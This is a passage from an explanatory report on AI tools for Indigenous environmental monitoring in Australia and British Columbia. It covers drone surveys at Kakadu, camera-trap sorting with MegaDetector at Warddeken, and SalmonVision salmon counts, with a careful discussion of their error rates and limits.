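| Sensitive information might end up in an open database | Jawoyn people give or refuse consent as the team collects, analyses and uses the data |
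| Traditional Owners might lose their place in decisions about Country | Traditional Owners always send an elder to be present when the team uses the equipment |

They also agreed that young people would film Traditional Owners talking about healthy Country, so that the technology would bring the generations together. For the wider Kakadu project, Microsoft designed three levels of data access, one for Traditional Owners and elders, one for researchers and one for the public. The code for the models is public, but the project can still withhold images of a sacred place.

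The rules affect what the monitoring can find, because a drone that avoids a restricted area leaves a gap in the map. The team should not fill that gap with an estimate and treat it as survey data. Australian law already limits how high drones can fly, but on a later trip a Jawoyn Traditional Owner explained that pilots also had to stay low because of the sacred sites. A higher flight would cover more ground but might bring a forbidden place into view.

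Requiring an elder to be present limits how much labour the technology can save. Microsoft promoted its AI as "removing the need for people to physically collect" data and review long videos. Few people would miss the tedious work of reviewing video, but a Jawoyn Traditional Owner told the researchers to bring Traditional Owners along when setting up the equipment, so that they would still be "learning and listening to Country". Elijah Gayoso, a young co-researcher at Jarrangbarnmi, enjoyed learning how the equipment worked but said people needed to see the place in person and not just hear it through a laptop. If an automated survey meant fewer trips, it could improve the data for the Country indicator but lower the indicators for culture and knowledge.

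Who gets trained also affects which places a community can monitor. Women rangers at Nardab asked for drone training, partly so they could care for women's sites. A programme that trained only men might have no suitable pilot for those sites.

CSIRO's *Responsible use of drones* recommends the approach to others who use drones on Indigenous land. Macdonald and colleagues expect the details to vary, because each place has its own people and laws. They also point out that the rules worked because the drones were small and short-range. An elder can stand beside a pilot who must keep the drone in sight, which isn't possible when the pilot is in another city. Macdonald and colleagues knew of no protocols for such remote flights.

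### From 50 geese to 1,800

Published accounts agree on roughly how much the number of magpie geese increased but not on how long it took. Microsoft wrote that the geese rose from 50 in 2018 to more than 1,800 within nine months. The Canberra Times gave the period as a year, and the project's researchers later wrote that the number had reached the higher figure by 2020. None of these accounts explains whether both counts used the same method.

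The researchers reported that para grass cover fell from 67% in 2018 to 17% in late 2019. According to The Canberra Times, spraying and burning had removed the weed from about 90 hectares, less than 3% of the area it had invaded across the park.

The count rose 36-fold, from 50 to 1,800. Geese cannot breed that fast, so if the counts are roughly right, nearly all the additional birds must have flown in from elsewhere. The increase therefore does not show that Kakadu as a whole had more geese, though it is still good news for Bininj families who hunt at Nardab.

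Some of the increase may also have come from better visibility, because tall, dense grass can hide geese from a drone and spraying removes that cover. If, hypothetically, the grass hid half the birds in 2018, there would have been 100 geese rather than the 50 counted, and the rise would be 18-fold, assuming the later count was complete. Visibility alone could explain the whole change only if the first survey had missed about 97% of the birds, which seems unlikely.

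Season and rainfall are harder to rule out. Two counts nine months apart fall in different seasons, with different amounts of water on the floodplain. The 2026 paper *Improving wetland management through First Nations' knowledge and a spatial visualisation tool* reports that changing rainfall is altering flooding patterns and magpie goose habitat in Kakadu. It discusses a tool that can track open water at Mamukala, another wetland in the park. Similar records for Nardab could show whether 2018 was an unusually poor year for geese.

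A comparison site would help to separate these effects. The team could have counted geese on the same dates, with the same method, at a similar wetland that rangers had not yet sprayed. The calculation is simple:

Effect of weed control = change at the treated site − change at the untreated site

In the table below, the Nardab figures are those the partners reported, and the others are invented.

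| Site | First count | Later count | Change | Estimated effect of weed control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nardab, treated | 50 | 1,800 | +1,750 | |
| Untreated site, few geese arrive | 50 | 100 | +50 | 1,700 geese |
| Untreated site, many geese arrive | 50 | 1,300 | +1,250 | 500 geese |

If few geese had arrived at the untreated site, weed control would probably explain most of the rise at Nardab, but if many had arrived, most of that rise would probably have happened without it. Several sites of each kind would be better than one, and they would need to be far enough apart that birds leaving an untreated wetland did not simply settle on a treated one. Rangers could not have treated all 3,500 invaded hectares at once, so they could have staggered the spraying and used areas due for later treatment as the comparison.

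Even without a comparison, there are good reasons to think weed control helped. Para grass displaces the plants geese eat and fills the space where they nest, and the birds returned after rangers removed it. Other evidence does not depend on the goose model. Michael Douglas, a University of Western Australia ecologist on the team, told Cranney that women were collecting turtles again and that people were calling the floodplain their supermarket. The National Environmental Science Program reported that turtles recovered and that people could reach hunting sites more easily. Bininj had chosen both as signs of success, and hunters can judge them without a drone. Bininj had also wanted the spraying and may have been inclined to see it as successful, but they would know whether they were catching turtles.

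AI's contribution is much less certain. Traditional Owners had already chosen the priority areas, but the system could show rangers sooner which treatments had worked, so that they made better use of their next day of spraying. Perry believed it had sped up the project's results. To test that, researchers would need to compare how much para grass rangers removed per day of work at sites where they used the dashboard and at sites where they relied on their own observations. A simpler first step would be to record each time a drone result changed a ranger's plan. The final report's examples of decisions come from people's ratings and discussions, and none clearly depends on a model's output.

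### The programme beyond Kakadu

The partners published the system's code on GitHub so that other Indigenous groups could use it. Perry told Cranney that he wanted the model to be "universal" and that it would improve as more people contributed. A group elsewhere would probably need local images and labels, because the model could lose accuracy in a new place, as the camera-trap models did. The group would also need a drone pilot, an internet connection that could handle uploading thousands of photographs, and someone to maintain the software.

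A later programme tried to build those skills. NAILSMA's *Healthy Country AI* describes a $2.6 million training scheme that NAILSMA, the North Australian Indigenous Land and Sea Management Alliance, developed with CSIRO and funders including the Telstra Foundation. Three Indigenous organisations in Queensland joined, each with different problems:

- Aak Puul Ngantam works with Wik Traditional Owners and rangers on Cape York's west coast to reduce threats to turtles.
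- Normanby Land Management is trying to reduce the soil that washes from eroded cattle country towards the Great Barrier Reef.
- Kalan Enterprises monitors the damage that feral pigs do to wetlands.

These groups could adopt the order of work used in Kakadu, in which local people choose the problem and then help develop the tools, but none could simply reuse a model that counts magpie geese. Ricky Archer, NAILSMA's chief executive, repeated the concern heard at Jarrangbarnmi that new technologies might replace people's connection to Country. He said the best way to look after Country was to be there.

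NAILSMA's undated page describes the partners as still building the technology and turning their methods into training modules. It doesn't report how many rangers were trained or how the work affected turtles, erosion or pigs. Dion Creek of Kalan Enterprises said the organisation had committed to using the new approaches in its daily work, which was then still a plan.

The Kakadu project's own records are sparse after 2022. The latest output listed on its National Environmental Science Program page is a December 2022 paper, *Coproduction mechanisms to weave Indigenous knowledge, artificial intelligence, and technical data*, whose authors include Traditional Owners, rangers and Microsoft's van Bodegraven. Cathy Robinson, who led the project, told Cranney in 2019 that rangers kept using the information when the researchers left, but at that time the project still had funding and the researchers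 returned regularly.

It is unclear whether rangers at Nardab still fly the drone or use the dashboard in 2026, or whether the geese have stayed. Para grass remained across thousands of hectares of the park, so the cleared areas would have needed continued checking and probably more spraying. Rangers could do this without AI, but they would still need money for herbicide and staff.

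## Camera-trap sorting with the Warddeken rangers

Published accounts of the Kakadu project don't include figures for how much work its image models saved, but rangers in the Warddeken Indigenous Protected Area, further east in the stone country of West Arnhem Land, have them. They used the object detector MegaDetector to set aside camera-trap photographs without animals, and still named the animals themselves. This cut the number of photographs they had to review by 81.4% and the time needed from six months to two. An American study from the same year found that software could also name the species, with little effect on the scientific conclusions for most of the animals it covered, so it is less obvious why rangers should keep naming them.

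The photographs come from the Mayh (animal) programme. According to Karrkad Kanjdji Trust's *Warddeken Indigenous Protected Area*, the programme began in 2017 at the request of Nawarddeken Traditional Owners and aims to increase the number of small mammals. Motion-triggered cameras stand at up to 60 sites, and rangers combine the results with their people's knowledge to decide what kind of burning would help the animals. The work has uncovered fragile populations of *djabbo*, the northern quoll, and *yirlinkirrkkirr*, the white-throated grasswren.

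Warddeken rangers were using camera traps before anyone added AI. The National Environmental Research Program's *Warddeken Camera Trap Results 2013* (2015) describes how the rangers and Northern Territory Government scientists set cameras beside box traps and pitfall traps to compare the methods. They also tested how many cameras to use, where to put them and what bait worked.

### What MegaDetector does

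MegaDetector processes one photograph at a time. It draws a box around anything it classifies as an animal, a person or a vehicle, and gives each box a confidence score. It does not identify species. A photograph of a lion and a zebra would produce two "animal" detections, according to Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Users then choose a threshold and treat photographs that score below it as empty. Microsoft suggests starting between 0.15 and 0.3. These thresholds are low, so the software keeps most photographs of animals, along with some false alarms from moving plants and odd lighting. Nobody has to delete the rest, because the software can sort photographs into "probably animal" and "probably empty" folders, and people can decide whether to open the second one.

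The model runs on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection. MegaDetector's user guide gives a speed of 30,000 to 50,000 photographs a day, so Warddeken's 925,088 would take 19 to 31 days. A computer with a suitable graphics processor could finish in one to three days. Processing photographs locally would have suited the Magnetawan team, which did not want to release its own. The developers also offer to process large backlogs for free, but a group that accepts has to send them its photographs.

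In outside tests, version 5, released in 2022, detected between 90% and 99% of the animal photographs. In one test from a project in Vietnam, the older version 4 detected only 63%. The developers tell users not to trust these figures until they have tried the model on their own photographs.

The software is worse at detecting small and camouflaged animals than large mammals, which matters for a programme about small mammals. It also works poorly on cameras that point straight down. Version 5 often missed reptiles, and a version released in July 2025 handles them better but still misses some. However, in a 2025 study of small animals, version 5 detected 98% of them. Warddeken's result would depend on its cameras, vegetation and the threshold it chose.

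### Consultation and the division of work

Warddeken Land Management, which employs the rangers, carried out the study with Charles Darwin University and CSIRO. *Reimagining artificial intelligence applications for Indigenous-led community-based wildlife monitoring* appeared in *Conservation Science and Practice* in 2026. Morse (2026) reports in *Indigenous rangers play key role in critical wildlife monitoring* that "extensive consultation around implementation and safeguards" came before the software.

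The university's announcement, republished as Eco News' *Rangers reimagine AI in wildlife monitoring* (2026), gives the safeguards' purpose but does not list them. Cara Penton, Warddeken's ecological monitoring officer and a researcher at the university, said the priority was to protect local voices, knowledge and jobs. Suzanna Nabulwad, a senior *daluk* (woman) ranger, said rangers need to talk to their elders to use technology "the right way on Country". The Karrkad Kanjdji Trust says consultation is continuous across the programme, so that people with customary links to an area take part in the work there.

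Any rules for camera traps would have to cover photographs of people. MegaDetector labels people separately from animals, so staff could use it to set those photographs aside before anyone else sees them. The same labels would make it easier to find every photograph of a person, so someone has to decide who may use them.

Rangers had also been building their own authority over digital tools. NESP Resilient Landscapes Hub's *Digital Women Rangers Program final report* (2024) describes a programme that began in early 2022 after Indigenous women rangers asked for a culturally safe way to collect, use and share data. It began as part of the Healthy Country AI training work. Women rangers helped design training modules on tools such as camera traps and drones. A ranger who completes a module earns a digital badge, which a senior cultural authority and a technical authority must both verify. Nabulwad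 chairs the committee that governs the programme, according to Charles Darwin University's *Health of Priority Waterholes and Digital Confidence with Warddeken (Daluk) Rangers* (2025).

Penton and Nabulwad's reasons for keeping people involved are mostly about rangers enjoying their work. Nabulwad said that looking at the images makes the job more interesting, and that new rangers need to learn how to do it so that they enjoy their jobs. Penton said the aim was to make jobs more enjoyable, "not that we're just using AI for everything". Leaving the empty photographs to the software and the animals to the rangers fits this aim well, since few people want to click through three-quarters of a million empty photographs.

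Other Indigenous groups have divided the work differently. SBS's *Rangers make finding platypus their ngunba one priority* describes Eyes on Country, a First Nations-led project in which 11 groups across Australia are designing their own monitoring. Their tools include Wildlife Insights, an online platform whose AI also suggests the species.

### What the rangers gained

| Measure | Before | With MegaDetector | Change |
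|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs to review | 925,088 | 172,290 | −81.4% |
| Time to process them | 6 months | 2 months | −67% |
| Average processing time per fortnight | 52.6 hours | 41.8 hours | −21% |

The last row looks disappointing beside the others. The three fit together if the rangers worked nearly as many hours each fortnight but for far fewer fortnights:

Before: 13 fortnights × 52.6 hours ≈ 684 hours

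After: 4.33 fortnights × 41.8 hours ≈ 181 hours

On this reading, total work fell by almost three-quarters. The time per photograph rose from about 2.7 seconds to 3.8, as expected once the empty photographs, which are quick to sort, were gone. But the announcement doesn't say what period the fortnightly averages cover. If they apply to the whole year, the saving is 10.8 hours a fortnight, or about 280 hours a year. It also mentions "1572 hours of data" without saying whether these were hours of camera time or of rangers' work.

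The 81.4% figure comes from a direct count of what the software removed. The time savings are less certain because they come from comparing one period with another. The rangers' digital skills were also improving, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

Morse reports that rangers spent more of their time identifying species and that overall engagement in land management increased. The rangers also documented language, ran workshops, and made posters, newsletters and videos about the results, some of them for younger generations. The photographs suit language work because a clear picture of an animal gives an elder and a young ranger a reason to record its name and what people know about it. The steering committee in Kakadu would have counted such activities as signs of healthy Country in their own right.

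Neither Morse nor the university says how many hours went to each activity, or whether Warddeken hired more or fewer people. A manager could have cut hours when the software saved time. The rangers' organisation decided to let them keep that time, and the decision had little to do with the software.

### Animals among the "empty" photographs

MegaDetector set aside 752,798 of Warddeken's photographs. Some of them probably showed animals. The calculation below uses the real totals, but both error rates are invented:

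1. Suppose 10% of the 172,290 photographs that the software kept were false alarms. Then 155,061 showed animals.
2. Suppose the software found 95% of all the photographs with animals (its recall). Then there were 155,061 / 0.95 ≈ 163,222 in total.
3. The software therefore discarded 163,222 − 155,061 = 8,161 photographs of animals.

Those 8,161 would make up only 1.1% of the discarded pile, so someone flicking through it could easily conclude that it was empty.

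False alarms are much easier to measure than missed animals, as with the gibbon recordings. In *Multi‐Species Impacts of Invasive Opuntia Cacti on Mammal Habitat Use*, MegaDetector helped researchers cut 1,726,954 photographs to 186,861. Online volunteers then reviewed the remaining photographs, agreed on an answer for 174,336, and judged 22,714 of those (13%) to be empty.

An overall error rate can also hide a serious problem with one species. These figures are invented too:

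| | Wallabies | Quolls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs taken | 20,000 | 40 | 20,040 |
| Recall | 98% | 70% | 97.9% |
| Photographs kept | 19,600 | 28 | 19,628 |
| Photographs discarded | 400 | 12 | 412 |

The software has lost almost a third of the quoll photographs, despite a high combined recall of 97.9%. Losing 400 wallaby photographs would hardly matter.

The importance of the 12 lost quoll photographs depends on when the cameras took them. Suppose the 40 came from ten visits of four photographs each. If the errors were random, the chance of losing all four photographs from a visit would be 0.3⁴, or less than 1%, and the rangers would probably still know about all ten visits. But the software is likely to miss the same quoll in the same dark corner four times in a row. In the worst case, the 12 lost photographs include every photograph from three visits. Charles Darwin University's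 *Dr Cara Penton* gives the monitored area as more than 13,000 km². With at most 60 camera sites across it, one of those visits could be the only sign of quolls for a long way around.

Rangers can check for such losses by opening some of the discarded photographs. A random sample of 1,000 would take about 45 minutes at the earlier pace and, with the invented rates above, would turn up about 11 animals. That is enough for a rough estimate of the overall miss rate. It would almost certainly not find a quoll:

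Chance of at least one quoll photograph = 1 − (1 − 12/752,798)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.6%

It would be far more efficient to look for quolls in all the photographs from a few sites where rangers expect them, or in those that scored just below the threshold, than in a random sample.

### Strong data

Penton calls data "strong" when people have helped collect, verify and process it. She said it is up to those people how they use the data in their own decisions about Country.

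Penton's term "strong data" describes who was involved, whereas a statistician would usually mean something like a large sample with few errors. Involving rangers can improve accuracy, because a ranger who set up a camera may remember that a fire went through or that the camera had slipped. It can also make the results more useful. Rangers who have seen the photographs themselves have more reason to rely on them when they plan a burn, and can explain them to the Traditional Owners of that place.

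However many people take part in the sorting, the project still needs to measure errors, because a ranger may mistake one small mammal for another and make the record wrong.

People verify the 172,290 photographs that the detector keeps, but only the detector screens the other 752,798 unless someone checks a sample. By Penton's own standard, a finding that a species was absent from a site would be weaker than a finding that it was present. Regular checks of the discarded photographs would bring people back into that part of the work with little extra effort.

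### Identification without human review

Washington State University's *AI cuts wildlife tracking time from months to days* describes a 2026 study that removed people from the identification step. Daniel Thornton, a wildlife ecologist at the university, led it with colleagues at Google and elsewhere. They used photographs in which experts had already identified the animals, taken in Washington state, Glacier National Park in Montana and the Maya Biosphere Reserve in Guatemala. The researchers ran the photographs through SpeciesNet, Google's species classifier, and did not correct its output.

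They then built two sets of statistical models, one from the experts' identifications and one from the software's, and compared their conclusions. The two sets agreed in roughly 85% to 90% of cases on matters such as where a species lives and which environmental conditions affect it. People had typically needed six or seven months to prepare the data, while the automated process took about a week.

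The conclusions could agree despite many wrong labels because the researchers used occupancy models, which estimate the share of sites where a species lives from repeated observations and allow for animals that go undetected. For example, if an animal passes a camera on five nights and the software has an independent 80% chance of recognising it each night, the chance of missing it every night is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. The site would almost certainly still count as occupied.

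Wrong names can do more damage. Take an invented survey of 60 sites, with a rare species at three of them. A common lookalike visits each of the other 57 sites ten times, and the software mistakes it for the rare species 2% of the time:

Chance of at least one mistake at a site = 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

The software would wrongly record the rare species at about ten sites, so a map would show it at about 13 instead of three. Some occupancy models can correct for this, but they usually need verified records to estimate how often the software is wrong.

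Santoro, Gutiérrez‐Zapata and colleagues (2025) found in *Essential tools but overlooked bias* that missing animals and misidentifying them can each substantially bias occupancy models, especially for rare or nocturnal species. This is compatible with Thornton's results, which covered only a small subset of species. According to the university's account, AI still has trouble with very rare and easily confused animals, and many other uses of camera-trap data still need human review.

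*Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) reports that in general tests, SpeciesNet names the species 83% of the time, and 94.5% of those names are right. Out of 100 animals, it would name about 78 correctly and 5 wrongly, and give the other 17 only a broader category. At those rates, 155,000 animal photographs would produce about 7,000 wrong names. Rates in Arnhem Land could be better or worse. The original model lacked some Australian species, and the Wildlife Observatory of Australia has since trained a version that includes more of them.

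Thornton's study is therefore good evidence for automating a survey of common, distinctive mammals, but weaker evidence for a programme like Warddeken's, whose priorities include a rare quoll and a grasswren. Nobody has published the same comparison for Warddeken's photographs.

### What human checking is for

Accuracy is still a reason for people to check photographs of rare animals, but not every photograph. Rangers could check each one that the software labels as a priority species or classifies with low confidence, plus a sample of the rest. This would probably catch most of the important errors in much less than two months. The time saved could matter if results would otherwise arrive too late to plan the next season's burning.

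Local knowledge is particularly useful for catching errors that look plausible, because someone who knows which animals live in a place can immediately reject a species that doesn't. *Is conservation AI ready?* (Paez Salamanca, 2026) describes a community conservation group in Colombia that used ChatGPT to suggest names for animals in its camera-trap photographs. ChatGPT identified one small mammal as a species that does not live in Colombia. Paez Salamanca then tested GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, on 10,000 photographs of Colombian vertebrates from the website iNaturalist. For species with few photographs online, predicted accuracy was 41% among mammals and 6% to 12% in most other groups. The test was harsh, because the model had to name a species even when it was unsure, and newer or specialised models may do better.

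Employment is a separate reason to keep people identifying animals in the photos. The Mayh programme provides paid work for Traditional Owners and rangers, and those jobs matter however good the software is. That alone doesn't justify paying people to do something a computer does just as well, because the same wages could pay for burning, trips with elders or more language work. The rangers have already moved some of their hours to these activities. Identification is worth keeping as a job if rangers value it themselves, as Nabulwad does. The danger is that a funder will see only the saving and pay for fewer hours.

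Skill is a stronger reason for rangers to keep reviewing photographs. The work teaches new rangers to recognise animals, and if a team stopped doing it, eventually nobody there might be able to tell when the software was wrong. *The potential for AI to revolutionize conservation*, a 2025 study by 27 conservation and AI experts including Reynolds and Beery, lists the loss of essential conservation skills among the possible harms of AI. Rangers would not need to review everything to keep the skill. They could identify a few thousand photographs a year without seeing the software's answers, then compare those answers with their own. This would both train rangers and measure the software's errors. Photographs would still teach only part of what a ranger learns from tracks, calls and time on Country.

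Authority over the monitoring depends least on who labels the photographs, because labelling does not by itself give anyone a say in it. At Warddeken, Traditional Owners asked for the programme, and rangers use its results in their own decisions. They could keep both roles while letting software identify every wallaby.

They would need to correct the software and keep control of the photographs, though, and the available tools have not made this easy. Cowans (2026) argues in *wildtag.ai* that automated classification has largely solved photograph sorting, but that teams still lack a simple way to turn its predictions into verified data. Cowans's free desktop program runs models offline and lets several people share the checking. A ranger group could use it to review every animal, only the rare ones or a sample, and change that choice as the models improve.

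## Salmon counting at First Nations weirs in British Columbia

A salmon run may be over within two months, so First Nations fishery managers in British Columbia wanted counts while the fish were still swimming upriver. They could then base harvests on the number that had actually returned. Their partners built SalmonVision, software that counts fish in underwater video from weirs (fences across a river that guide salmon through a narrow gap). The Heiltsuk Nation used it in 2023 to decide on a harvest of about 500 sockeye. In the best of the season tests its developers have published, its count was 91% of the human count.

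### Counts in time for the harvest

Managers usually set salmon harvests using forecasts made before the season, but returns have become much harder to predict. Boats at sea also catch salmon from healthy and depleted rivers together. First Nations often fish in the rivers afterwards, so they bear the consequences if the forecast was too high.

Will Atlas, a scientist at the Wild Salmon Center, a conservation group based in Oregon, said that much of the video and sonar from salmon rivers is never used because nobody has time to review it (Wild Salmon Center, 2022). Atlas, Ma and colleagues (2023) write in *Wild salmon enumeration and monitoring using deep learning empowered detection and tracking* that reviewing the video takes hundreds to thousands of staff hours, and that the results usually arrive after fishing has ended.

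According to Atlas in *Artificial Intelligence, Meet Indigenous Fishing Technology* (DeNies, 2023), many First Nations partners had asked for automatic counts for this reason. Work began in 2020 with the Haida, Gitanyow and Skeena fisheries programmes, the Wild Salmon Center, the Pacific Salmon Foundation and Simon Fraser University.

The Narwhal reports that the Heiltsuk had stopped fishing sockeye on the Koeye River because they knew the population had fallen but not by how much. In 2023, the system's first full season there, they used its in-season counts to forecast the run and decided they could fish. Households with elders received three sockeye each and other households two. William Housty, associate director of the Heiltsuk Integrated Resource Management Department, said you would think people had "won the lottery".

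Housty also said that Heiltsuk managers, not the technology, made the decision after looking at the daily numbers. The harvest shows that the count arrived in time to be useful, but not how accurate it was, and The Narwhal gives no error rate for the Koeye.

### The ban on weirs and their return

Indigenous peoples around the North Pacific fished for salmon for at least 10,000 years before European colonists arrived. With weirs, they could fish each river's salmon separately and let enough through to spawn. The weirs also showed who held authority over the river.

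Canadian authorities banned weirs in the late 1800s. DeNies describes the ban as a way to consolidate control over fisheries. In the Pacific Salmon Foundation's *Artificial intelligence to monitor wild salmon* (2023), Atlas says the original Fisheries Act banned weirs to protect the canneries' financial interests. These explanations are compatible, because a government that controlled who could fish could also direct salmon to the canneries. The ban took away a source of food and a place where people could watch the run and manage it.

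Rebuilding a weir therefore has a political purpose as well as a practical one. Housty told DeNies that the Koeye weir expresses Heiltsuk title and rights. Another weir stands on the Kwakwa River, in a protected area that the Kitasoo Xai'xais Nation declared unilaterally in June 2022. Fisheries and Oceans Canada (DFO), the federal department that manages salmon fisheries, does not monitor the Kwakwa because its salmon support no major commercial fishery. The river is one of the Nation's most important sources of sockeye.

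### From video to a count

Atlas and colleagues developed the method with video from two weirs in the Skeena River watershed. The Gitanyow Fisheries Authority runs the one on the Kitwanga River, and the Skeena Fisheries Commission runs the one on the Bear River with other Indigenous partners. At each weir, salmon swim through a box fitted with a camera. The method has five steps:

1. Technicians draw a box around each fish and label its species. They do this in some frames, and software fills in the boxes between them. This produced about 532,000 labelled frames of 12 species.
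2. The team adds about a million frames without fish, because early models sometimes reported fish in empty water.
3. An object detector learns to find the fish and name their species.
4. A second model, a multi-object tracker, gives each fish an identity number and matches its position from one frame to the next. A fish that appears in 50 frames should therefore remain one fish.
5. Counting software adds one when a tracked fish passes a set point going upstream and subtracts one when a fish passes going downstream.

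Subtracting downstream trips matters because salmon sometimes turn back. A fish that goes up, drifts down and goes up again counts as 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If the tracker misses the downstream trip, the same fish counts as two.

The researchers used about 70% of the labelled video for training, 15% for choosing between versions of the model and 15% for the final test. They kept all frames from a video together so that nearly identical pictures of the same fish could not appear in both training and testing. The Kitwanga video all came from August to October 2019, so the test did not measure how well the model would work there in another year.

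### What the 2023 scores measured

The best model had a mean average precision of 67.6% on video from the two rivers combined, which does not mean that it counted 67.6% of the fish. It scored above 90% for coho and above 80% for sockeye. These figures are now three years old.

To calculate the score, the researchers compare the model's boxes with those that people drew. A detection is correct if it has the right species and the boxes overlap enough:

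Overlap = area inside both boxes / total area covered by the two boxes

The overlap must be at least 0.5. For example, if each box covers 100 square centimetres of the screen and the boxes share 70, the overlap is 70/130, or 0.54, and the detection passes. If they share 60, the overlap is 60/140, or 0.43, and the detection fails even though the model has found the fish.

The researchers then vary the confidence threshold and measure precision at different levels of recall. Averaging these values gives one score per species, called average precision. Mean average precision is the average of the species scores, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. If coho scored 90%, sockeye 80% and pink salmon 25%, the mean would be 65%, even if nearly all the fish were coho.

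Pink salmon scored only 25% in the study, although there were many in the training data. The two best models named them correctly in 40% of cases and often confused them with sockeye, coho or rainbow trout. Atlas and colleagues suggest that this is because male pinks develop a hump and a hooked jaw, which make them look very different from females. The models also had trouble with steelhead and young male Chinook, called jacks, because the training data contained few of them and each appeared at only one of the two weirs.

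Confusing species could seriously affect a harvest. Suppose 5,000 sockeye and 10,000 pinks pass a weir, and the software correctly identifies every sockeye but mistakes 5% of the pinks for sockeye. The sockeye count would be 500 too high, which is as many as the Heiltsuk harvested in 2023.

Atlas and colleagues wanted a score above 90% before managers relied on automatic counts. The model met that standard for coho but not overall. The Pacific Salmon Foundation later described the coho result as 90% accuracy for "automated counts of coho", but the score measured detection in individual frames, not the accuracy of counts.

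### How a good detector can miscount

If the detector misses a slow fish in many frames, the system still counts it once as long as the tracker links the detections from the other frames. A fast fish may appear in only two or three frames, so a few missed detections can leave it out of the count. If one fish hides another, the tracker may count them as one or swap their identity numbers when they separate.

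The team ran the tracker on Bear River video from 15 August to 7 September 2022. The software counted 4,949 fish, 60% of the 8,239 that people had counted. Its counting rule discarded fish that crossed the picture in fewer than four frames, which is less than about 0.4 seconds at 10 frames a second. When the team changed only that rule, to accept fish seen in a single frame, the count rose to 7,487, or 91% of the human count.

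The 91% is encouraging, but the researchers chose the new rule after seeing that the first count was too low, so it is not an independent test. Accepting a single frame also makes false alarms more likely, and these could offset some of the fish that the software still missed. The human count may also have been too low, because technicians reviewed only clips selected by motion-sensing software, which could miss fast sockeye. The count combined all fish, so it does not show whether the software counted each species correctly.

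More recent sonar research has found the same gap between detection and counting. Sonar uses sound to make images in muddy water and can cover a river without a weir, but it usually cannot tell salmon species apart. The SalmonVision team uses it on the Yakoun River in Haida territory. Van Horn, Stathatos and colleagues (2026), in *CFC26*, tested a different sonar system at eleven sites between Alaska and California, including the Chemainus and Nanaimo rivers in British Columbia. They measure errors in each direction of travel and conclude that a good detection score does not reliably indicate a good count.

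An invented example shows why direction matters:

| | Upstream | Downstream | Net upstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Model A | 85 | 35 | 50 |
| Model B | 85 | 5 | 80 |

Both models' counts are off by 15 fish in each direction, for a total error of 30 out of 120 crossings, or 25%. But Model B's estimate of the net run is exactly right, while Model A's is 30 fish too low.

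At the Chemainus, the version with the lowest total error, 39%, had a directional error of −100%, meaning its mistakes cancelled out the entire net movement of fish. This figure is uncertain because the Chemainus data contained only 22 clips and the researchers trained each version once. Across most sites and training methods, though, the system undercounted fish moving in the main direction. An undercount makes overfishing less likely but could keep a community from fishing when there are enough salmon.

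Human counts also contain errors. When Van Horn and colleagues had people relabel older video from one channel of Alaska's Kenai River, the second labellers found 55.1% more fish tracks than the first had marked.

### Moving a model to another river

Atlas and colleagues tested the same type of model on Kitwanga video after training it on different data:

| Training video | Mean average precision at Kitwanga |
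|---|---|
| Kitwanga only | 69.4% |
| Kitwanga and Bear | 70.2% |
| Bear only | 3.3% |

The two weirs had identical camera boxes, but the water, the colour and size of the fish, and the mix of species differed. The 3.3% probably exaggerates the effect of moving a model from one river to another, because the Bear River data contained only about 32,000 labelled frames. But models trained on the much larger Kitwanga set also did poorly at the Bear River, so a lack of data was not the only cause.

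A Chinook salmon is silvery near the sea and turns dark or red as it approaches its spawning ground, so Chinook could look very different at two weirs on the same river.

Training on local labels often reduces counting errors, but not always. In the sonar tests, a model trained without data from California's Mad River had a total counting error of 80% there. Including Mad River data in the training reduced the error to 33%. At the Eel River, also in California, the error was still 80% after local training, probably because the fish were small and far from the sensor. A Nation should therefore test a model on its own video before paying people to label thousands more frames, since it may need to move the camera instead.

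In 2024, Christina Service, science lead at the Kitasoo Xai'xais Nation's stewardship authority, told The Narwhal that the model still needed adjusting for conditions in the Kwakwa River, such as the colour of the water. Staff would have to review that year's footage by hand, so the weir could not yet provide the automatic in-season count that was the reason for using AI.

### Who checks uncertain detections

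*Exploring Multimodal Foundation AI and Expert-in-the-Loop* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the SalmonVision team planned to handle doubtful cases. When the detector had low confidence, a vision-language model, which can describe pictures in words, would suggest a species and explain why. If the answer was still uncertain, fisheries experts would review the frames and correct the label in a web app. The team would then use these corrections for further training.

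Xu and colleagues describe a case where a vision-language model misidentified a sockeye as a Chinook. An expert corrected the error, explaining that sockeye have no black spots on their backs or tails. Reviewers need experience, because the team found that inexperienced labellers added errors.

This process catches mistakes only when the software has low confidence in its result. It would miss a pink salmon labelled as a sockeye with high confidence, or the fast fish in the Bear River that never entered the count. As with the photographs MegaDetector set aside at Warddeken, someone also has to check material the software did not flag. Staff could fully recount a few randomly chosen hours each week and compare their totals for each species with the software's, which would give managers an error rate for their own river during the season.

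### The pilots in 2025 and 2026

The project has grown since the 2023 study. The Pacific Salmon Foundation's *How tech is driving innovation for salmon*, an undated page that mentions results from 2025, describes pilots with First Nations groups at 12 sites in British Columbia and Alaska. According to the page, managers can now assess returns in near real time. *Science for salmon conservation and management across multiple scales*, a DFO report (Lagasse, Enns and colleagues, 2026), lists ten river systems for computer-vision counts, including those already described and the Taku, Atnarko and Wannock.

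More sites do not necessarily mean better accuracy. In its 2025 and 2026 papers, the team explains how it intends to measure performance but reports no new scores for detection or counting. The underlying models have improved a great deal since 2023, so today's system may be much better than the published figures, but managers would need results from their own weirs to know.

Power is another limit. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainable Intelligence for the Wild*, report that a constant satellite connection drained the batteries at one solar-powered pilot station to their safety limit within 72 hours of cloudy weather. The team cut the connection to about two hours a day. A daily update should be enough for most harvest decisions, but two hours leaves little time to upload video for experts to review. Li and colleagues propose sending only the most uncertain cases and letting experts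 add identification rules in short notes, so the team does not have to retrain the model.

Equipment and installation cost about $50,000 per site, Skeena Fisheries Commission biologist Janvier Doire told The Narwhal. Many streams will probably remain without a camera. The Wuikinuxv Nation is a SalmonVision partner, but its crews still walk the streams of Rivers Inlet every summer to count salmon (Gupta, 2026, *A last-ditch effort to revive salmon stocks takes shape on BC’s central coast*). DFO once funded a large counting programme, but a handful of people now do the work on a very small budget (Gamage, 2026, *Meet BC’s Salmon Creek Walkers*).

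### Who holds the video, labels and model

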